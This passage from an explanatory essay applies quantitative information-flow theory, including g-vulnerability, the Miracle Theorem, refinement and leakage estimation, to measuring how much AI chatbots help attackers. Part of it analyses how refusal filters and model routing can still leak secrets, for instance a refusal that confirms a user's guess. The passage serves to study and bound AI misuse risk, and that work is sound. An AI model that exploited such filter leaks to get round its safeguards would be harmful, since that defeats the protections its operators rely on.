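The argument treats the attacker's time and money as interchangeable, which Carlini and colleagues call simplistic, and it leaves out that owners of rare locks may use the same chatbot to find and fix the flaws. Carlini and colleagues also expected the models of 2025 to add little for states, which already had all the resources they needed. But the basic point doesn't depend on how good the models are. A test that uses only hard, valuable targets could show no change while the harm from easy, neglected ones grows.

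### Attitude to risk

Apart from Kamatsuka and Yoshida's risk-averse forecasters, every adversary so far has cared only about the average payoff. Some people prefer a safe small gain to a risky large one, and others are attracted by long odds. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, include such preferences by replacing the ordinary average in the definition of vulnerability:

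V_f(π) = max_w f⁻¹( Σ_x π(x) f(g(w, x)) )

The function f converts coins into their value to the adversary, and f⁻¹ converts the average value back into coins. The result is the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that the adversary would value as much as the gamble. If the graph of f is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is ordinary g-vulnerability.

Suppose each of three thieves has 100 coins. Success would leave them with 400 coins and failure with none. A chatbot raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, and the thieves can't tell in advance whether an attempt will work:

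| Attitude to risk | f(m) | Chance needed to try | Certainty equivalent | Uplift in coins | Chance that the box opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | √m | 50% | 100 to 100 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Neutral | m | 25% | 100 to 160 | 60 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Seeking | m² | 6.25% | 179 to 253 | 74 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The risk-seeking thief has the largest payoff uplift, but harm increases most with the risk-neutral thief, who would not have tried without the chatbot. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that a risk-averse thief was risk-neutral would predict an attack that never happens. The best evidence of risk appetite would be the odds at which past attackers went ahead, but risk appetite is again hard to separate from overconfidence, because a thief who tries at a 10% chance may like risk or may think the chance is 50%.

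Accounting for the adversary's attitude to risk doesn't usually require new mathematics. If the adversary evaluates every uncertainty with the same function f, the evaluator can use f(g(w, x)) as the gain function, and all the results of the standard theory still hold, including the guarantee that information never hurts on average. Zarrabian and Sadeghi allow a separate function for averaging over outputs so they can derive several existing privacy measures from the same framework.

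The definition requires f⁻¹ to be convex, which allows adversaries who are neutral or averse to risk but excludes risk-seekers. To see why, suppose the risk-seeking thief has a 50% chance of success, which is worth about 283 coins to them. An oracle then reveals whether the attempt would work. The thief gets 400 coins if it would, and stays at home with 100 if it wouldn't. The plain average is 250, so the oracle seems to have cost the thief 33 coins, even though the thief now has 100 coins in the bad case instead of none. Averaging with m² throughout gives about 292, which correctly counts the oracle as a benefit. Evaluators should therefore use the same function for both averages when modeling risk-seekers, since someone willing to ruin their own life for a small chance of success is the kind of adversary they worry about.

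*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) also extends the theory, by making the gain a function of the probability that the adversary guesses correctly. In one example, the gain rises in proportion to that probability up to a cap. This could describe a blackmailer who needs to be sure enough of a secret to make a credible threat but gains nothing from further certainty.

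### When the defender reacts

The guarantee that information never hurts the adversary also holds only if nobody else responds to it. When a defender can respond, information can leave the adversary worse off.

Suppose a box contains 10 coins and an attempt to open it costs the thief 1. The thief's chance of success is 0.2 without a chatbot and 0.6 with one. The owner can buy an alarm for 3 coins, which cuts the chance to 0.05 in either case. The owner decides first, knowing whether thieves have the chatbot:

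| | Thief's payoff | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, so no alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Chatbot, owner doesn't react | 5 | 6 |
| Chatbot, owner buys the alarm | 0 (stays at home) | 3 |

Without the chatbot, the owner expects to lose 2 coins, so the alarm isn't worth buying. If the chatbot becomes public, the expected loss without an alarm rises to 6 coins, so the owner buys one and the thief doesn't attempt the theft. The chatbot has lowered the thief's payoff from 1 coin to 0. The thief couldn't prevent this by promising not to use the chatbot, because the owner has no reason to believe a thief. An evaluator who held the owner's behaviour fixed would calculate a payoff uplift of 4 coins, which is correct only for a thief who gets the chatbot secretly or acts before the owner does. The owner is also worse off because they now have to pay for protection, and a count of thefts wouldn't measure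 that harm.

A defender's reaction can also help the attacker. Suppose thieves succeed 60% of the time against boxes without alarms, so every owner has bought an alarm. A new chatbot raises the thieves' chance of success against a box with an alarm from 5% to 40%. The alarm now saves the owner only 2 coins of expected loss and still costs 3, so the owner stops paying for it. The thief's payoff rises from 0 to 5 coins, compared with 3 if the owner had kept the alarm. Guo, Potter and colleagues warn of this outcome. In their formula, a defender gives up when the chance of a successful attack exceeds 1 − C/V, where C is now the cost of defence. This assumes that an undefended target is certain to fall. More generally, a defence is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

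The faster defenders react, the sooner evaluators need to take their reactions into account. Guo, Potter and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install fixes for known security flaws. For such targets, a calculation that assumes fixed defences is probably reasonable for the first year after a model's release, but after that it may be badly wrong in either direction. Guo, Potter and colleagues expect attackers to benefit first and defenders to catch up later, as AI helps to write, test and install the fixes. They therefore recommend giving defenders access to new models before anyone else. In the first example, an owner who learned about the chatbot before it went on sale could install the alarm before the first thief tried to use the chatbot.

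## Bounds that hold for any prior and any gain function

An evaluator who doesn't know what attackers believe or want can still ask how large the uplift could be in the worst case. The *capacity* of a channel is its largest leakage over all priors, all gain functions, or both. If the capacity is small, wrong assumptions about attackers matter little.

### The Miracle Theorem

The best-known bound needs only the channel table. Take the largest entry in each column and add these maxima up:

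M(C) = Σ_y max_x C(x, y)

If no gain is negative, then for every prior and every gain function

V(π, C) ≤ M(C) × V(π)

Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem. The proof replaces each C(x, y) in the formula for V(π, C) with the largest entry in its column. No term gets smaller, because the gains aren't negative. The column maximum doesn't depend on the secret or the action, so it moves outside the maximum over actions, and V(π) remains for each output.

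In the locked-box example with codes A, B and C, each column contains 0.7 once and 0.15 twice, so M is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The advice can therefore multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most 2.1. For the one-try thief, whose prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is only 1.4. A thief who thinks the codes are equally likely reaches the bound, because the chance of opening the box rises from 1/3 to 0.7. The original thief also reaches it if the box holds 2 coins when the code is A, 3⅓ when it is B and 5 when it is C. Trying any code is then worth 1 coin on average without advice, and following the advice is worth 2.1. Alvim and colleagues prove that prizes inversely proportional to the prior probabilities always reach the bound if no probability is zero.

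The bound limits the average over outputs, so a single output can reveal much more. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two channels that both have an M of 2, for a secret with three equally likely values. In the first, every output raises the probability of some value from 1/3 to 2/3. In the second, one output appears a sixth of the time and identifies the secret with certainty. An evaluator who fears a rare but complete answer should examine each output separately.

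### Free text and narrow interfaces

M can't exceed the number of possible outputs, because no entry in the table is above 1. It can't exceed the number of possible secrets either, because each row adds up to 1.

Counting outputs gives no useful bound for free text. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, so counting them only limits the factor to 10^500. If a box has 10,000 possible codes, the number of secrets limits the factor to 10,000, but a chatbot that can output any text can reach that limit by outputting the right code.

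The bound does restrict an interface with few possible outputs. With k possible outputs, one reply multiplies the chance of success by at most k. Suppose a company lets people use a model only through an interface that replies "yes" or "no". If all the codes are equally likely, one reply can raise a thief's chance of opening the 10,000-code box in one try from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 5,000, however capable the model is and however clever the question.

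But n replies can together take k^n forms. Fourteen yes-or-no replies can take 16,384 forms, enough to identify the code, so the company also has to limit the number of questions. For sources that err independently, Kawamoto and colleagues give a tighter limit on the combined M, which is the product of the separate Ms. If each reply is right only 60% of the time, its M is 1.2, and ten such replies multiply the chance of success by at most 6.2 instead of 1,024.

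The same bounds apply to uplift over a baseline. Américo and colleagues prove that if the baseline and the model err independently once the secret is fixed, then

V(π, (B, C)) ≤ M(C) × V(π, B)

Without independence, this bound can fail. In the example with two buttons and two coin tosses, the chatbot's table has the same row for both buttons, so its M is 1. That would imply no uplift, but the chatbot raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 for a thief who has the manual. The bound from counting outputs still holds. The chatbot can only say heads or tails, so it can at most double the baseline, as it does here.

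### Apparently unrelated questions

A channel can reveal a secret that plays no part in how the channel works, if the adversary knows of a connection between the two. Suppose the owner of a box sets its code according to the weather forecast, and a thief knows the rule. The forecast then helps the thief work out the code, even though the forecasters used no information about the box.

Alvim and colleagues prove that if a channel depends only on Y, its leakage about another secret X is at most its capacity for Y, however X and Y are connected. A service that issues only four different forecasts can therefore raise the thief's chance of success at most fourfold. Dwork showed that useful databases can't avoid such leaks, but this bound lets a defender cap them without knowing what the adversary knows.

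For language models, this bound covers people who piece together an answer from replies to harmless-looking questions. A tool that sorts photographs into 500 species of bird can multiply someone's chance of success at any other task by at most 500 per photograph. The guarantee is very weak, but it requires no list of dangerous topics.

### Penalties break the ratio

The theorem fails if gains can be negative. If a wrong code gives the thief a gain of −0.9, the advice raises the expected gain from 0.05 to 0.43, a factor of 8.6 instead of 2.1. If a wrong code gives −3, the expected gain rises from 0 to 0.125, so no finite factor can bound the increase. The proof fails because replacing an entry with the column maximum now enlarges the losses as well as the gains.

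One remedy is to add the penalty to every gain, which makes them all non-negative and leaves the differences between them unchanged. If c is the largest possible loss, the theorem then gives

V(π, C) − V(π) ≤ (M(C) − 1) × (V(π) + c)

For the thief facing a penalty of 3, the right-hand side is 1.1 × 3 = 3.3. Even learning the code for certain is worth only 1 to this thief, so the bound is uninformative here. It is informative only if M is close to 1 or the possible losses are small.

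The original theorem is more useful when applied to quantities that can't be negative. The chance of success can't be, so the limit of 1 in 5,000 holds whatever penalty the thief faces. Harm to other people usually can't be either, so an evaluator can replace the gain with harm and conclude that the expected harm with the model is at most M times the greatest expected harm anyone could have caused without it. That greatest harm may be far more than a deterred attacker would actually have caused.

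### The largest difference

Because additive leakage has no upper limit unless the gains do, Alvim and colleagues' results for differences assume their rule that the payoff from any one action varies by at most 1 across the possible secrets. These results, with the corresponding ones for ratios, are:

| What the evaluator doesn't know | Largest ratio (no negative gains) | Largest difference (limited gains) |
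|---|---|---|
| Gain function | M(C), if no probability is zero | Quick to calculate |
| Prior | M(C) for exact guessing; no efficient general method found | NP-complete even for exact guessing |
| Both | M(C) | An optimization problem, solved exactly for two secrets |

If the prior is known, the largest difference is the average distance by which the outputs move the adversary's beliefs:

Σ_y p(y) × ½ Σ_x |π(x | y) − π(x)|

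Here p(y) is the probability of output y, and π(x | y) is the probability of x after seeing it. For the thief with the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this comes to 0.341, while the one-try thief's actual gain from the advice is 0.20. With a penalty of 3, the payoff from entering a code varies by 4, so the limit is 4 × 0.341 = 1.36, while the actual gain is 0.125. The limit allows negative gains, but it can be loose.

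The formula gives about 0.013 for the cancer test, even though the test is worth nothing to someone who only wants to guess the diagnosis when 1 person in 125 has cancer. The test is worth that much to someone deciding whether to treat, if missing a cancer is much worse than treating a healthy person.

This calculation takes time proportional to the size of the table, so it is fast for a table with three columns but infeasible for one with 10^500 columns.

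Searching for the worst prior is much harder. For exact guessing in one try, the worst prior makes some group of secrets equally likely and rules out the rest. The difference is then

(sum of column maxima within the group − 1) / (number of secrets in the group)

For the adviser, the worst group contains all three codes, and the difference is 1.1/3, or 0.37. But in another example from Alvim and colleagues, leaving out one of three secrets raises the difference from 0.33 to 0.40. An evaluator may therefore have to check every group, and 100 secrets form about 10^30 of them. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the difference can reach a given threshold is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof shows that such a method could find sets with no members in common within a large collection,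 a problem already known to be NP-complete.

### When one channel is always safer

Often the evaluator needs to know which of two systems leaks less, rather than how much either leaks. Suppose someone can turn the output of channel C into the output of channel D without knowing the secret:

D(x, z) = Σ_y C(x, y) R(y, z)

The channel R describes the processing, so D is a *refinement* of C. By the refinement theorem, D is a refinement of C exactly when V(π, D) ≤ V(π, C) for every prior and every gain function.

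One direction is easy. Anyone who has C's output can do the processing at home, so C must be worth at least as much to a perfect reasoner. (For a reasoner who can't do the processing, D may be worth more.)

The other direction is harder to prove. Suppose no processing turns C into D. The tables that processing can produce from C form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. D lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates D from it. The slope of that surface gives a number for each combination of secret and output, and these numbers are the gains of an adversary who prefers D to C. According to *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture notes, the theorem was long a conjecture in this field until McIver and colleagues proved it with this geometric method in 2014.

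Statisticians had studied the same question much earlier. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision. He showed that an experiment is more informative than any processed version of itself, but could prove the converse only for experiments that distinguish between two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to more hypotheses, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

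To test for refinement, an evaluator only needs to compare the channels for all gain functions when every secret is equally likely, as *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) notes. Making a secret twice as probable affects the choice of action in the same way as doubling every gain it brings, so the gain functions already cover the other priors. If both tables are known, the evaluator can instead look for an R that solves the equation above.

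### Filters as processing

A filter that reads a model's answer and then passes it on, shortens it or replaces it with a refusal is a channel R. The refinement theorem therefore guarantees that the filtered model gives a perfect reasoner no more payoff uplift than the unfiltered one, whatever the adversary believes or wants. This holds for every baseline, because an adversary with the baseline information and the full answer could run the filter themselves.

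The bound doesn't show how much the filter helps, and it covers only filters that use nothing except the chatbot's answer. Suppose a chatbot has no information about the code to a box and repeats whatever code a user suggests, while its filter stores the true code and blocks any answer containing it. The chatbot alone reveals nothing about the code, but with the filter added, a refusal confirms that the user's suggestion is right. The bound doesn't apply here because the output depends on the code stored in the filter as well as on the chatbot's answer.

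Sending some requests to a different model, as Anthropic does with suspicious cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, isn't processing either, since the second model's answers may contain information that the first model's don't. Américo and colleagues prove that replacing one component of such a mixture with a safer one can make the whole system leak more if users can't tell which component answered.

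For example, suppose a box opens with one of two equally likely codes, and a system sends each question to one of two models with equal probability. The first model always names the right code and the second always names the wrong one, so the system's answers are right half the time and give users no information. The company then replaces the second model with one that answers at random. The new model is safer by itself because its answers reveal nothing, whereas anyone who knew the old model was answering could choose the other code. But the system's answers are now right 75% of the time. If users can see which model answered, replacing a model with a safer one can't make the system less safe.

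The theorem is also about the adversary's payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that a filter reduces harm. A thief who is denied the combination may break through the wall instead.

### Why two models are rarely comparable

A model and its filtered version are comparable because the filtered output is computed from the model's output, but two separately trained models may not be. The newer model dominates the older one, meaning it is at least as useful to every adversary, only if the older model's answers can be reconstructed from the newer model's with the right probabilities for every possible secret. If the older model reveals even one fact that the newer one doesn't, neither model dominates, even if the newer one is better at almost everything.

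The Pisa lecture notes that present the refinement theorem, *Quantitative approaches to information protection*, have a good example. The secret is a 64-digit string of zeros and ones, all equally likely. Program A always reveals everything except the last three digits. Program B reveals the whole string an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. Ignoring tiny fractions, their values are:

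| Adversary | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no penalty | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Eight tries, no penalty | 1 | 1/8 |
| One try, loses 1 if wrong, may decline | 0 | 1/8 |

A is like a model that reliably narrows down the possibilities, and B is like one that usually fails but sometimes gives a complete answer that the user can recognize. Someone who can easily experiment should prefer A, while someone who would be caught after one mistake should prefer B.

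Doing at least as well on one kind of task under every prior isn't enough for refinement either. The lecture notes give two channels for a secret with three values. An adversary guessing the exact value does at least as well with the first channel as with the second, whatever the prior. If the values are equally likely, the success rates are 50% and 47%. But an adversary who only wants to know whether the secret is the third value succeeds 67% of the time with the first channel and 69% with the second. So a test that scores only exact answers can rank two models in the wrong order for an adversary who needs only a partial answer.

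If neither system dominates the other, no ranking of the two is right for everyone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes this point about medical classification, where the better source of advice can depend on how sure a doctor must be before treating.

Approximate comparisons may still be possible. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines an *informativeness gap*, the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another across all decisions with limited stakes. It limits the stakes in the same way as Alvim and colleagues do. If the gap is 0.01 in one direction and 0.20 in the other, the second forecaster is nearly dominant, since nobody could lose more than 0.01 by switching to it. In tests of four language models that forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin, most pairs were comparable in this sense within a very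 small tolerance. However, the models answered yes-or-no questions with a single probability, and models that write long answers about many subjects can differ in far more ways.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) makes more pairs comparable by assuming a decision maker who has no prior and plans for the worst case consistent with the data. But it also assumes that the decision maker sees the full distribution of outputs, and someone using a chatbot sees only a few answers.

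### Estimating an unknown channel

All these results assume that the evaluator knows the channel table. Nobody knows it for a language model, so the evaluator has to estimate it from samples. The simplest way is to set the secret to each possible value, run the system many times and count the outputs. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) explain in *F-BLEAU* that one counting tool needs many more samples than the number of secrets times the number of outputs. In their tests, counting took about 10,000 samples for a random channel with 100 secrets and 100 outputs. If an output never appeared in the samples, the method can only guess the secret that was most likely before seeing the output. With free text, almost every answer is new, so a system that leaks everything could look perfectly safe.

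Cherubin and colleagues instead guess the secret from the most similar output in the samples. For one channel with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, this reduced the number of samples needed from about 35,000 to 333. The method works when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as with running times or locations. Text is harder to compare this way, because two answers that differ by one digit can have opposite consequences and two with no words in common can mean the same thing. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to other gain functions by training a program to choose good actions directly instead of first estimating the table.

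No method is reliable for every system. Cherubin and colleagues point out that every estimator they study becomes accurate with unlimited data, but none can guarantee a given accuracy from a limited number of samples. They recommend trying several estimators.

A trained guesser's success rate is also only a lower bound, so it can prove that a leak exists but can't rule out a larger one. Sorting answers into categories such as "correct" and "incorrect" also gives only a lower bound. Sorting is a form of processing, so by the refinement theorem the categories can't be worth more than the full answers, and may be worth much less.

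A developer who has the model's weights can estimate M more easily when the secret is in the model's context. The developer can calculate how probable each sampled answer was under each candidate secret, and therefore how often the best guesser would be right. If all the candidates are equally likely, multiplying that success rate by their number gives M. Bhardwaj and colleagues identified which of four PINs a model held, or that it held none, 77% of the time, which showed that M was at least about 3.9 out of a possible 5. This method doesn't work for a fact of chemistry, because developers can observe only one row of its table.

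Rare leaks are hard to rule out even with a simple system. Suppose a model either refuses to give the code of the 10,000-code box or outputs it correctly, and it refuses in all 3,000 test runs. The true leak rate could still be about 0.1%, which would multiply a thief's chance of success in one try by eleven. The increase in percentage points is easier to bound than the ratio, because at that leak rate a single question adds only about 0.1 percentage points. But if the thief could ask 1,000 times and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting the code would be 63%.
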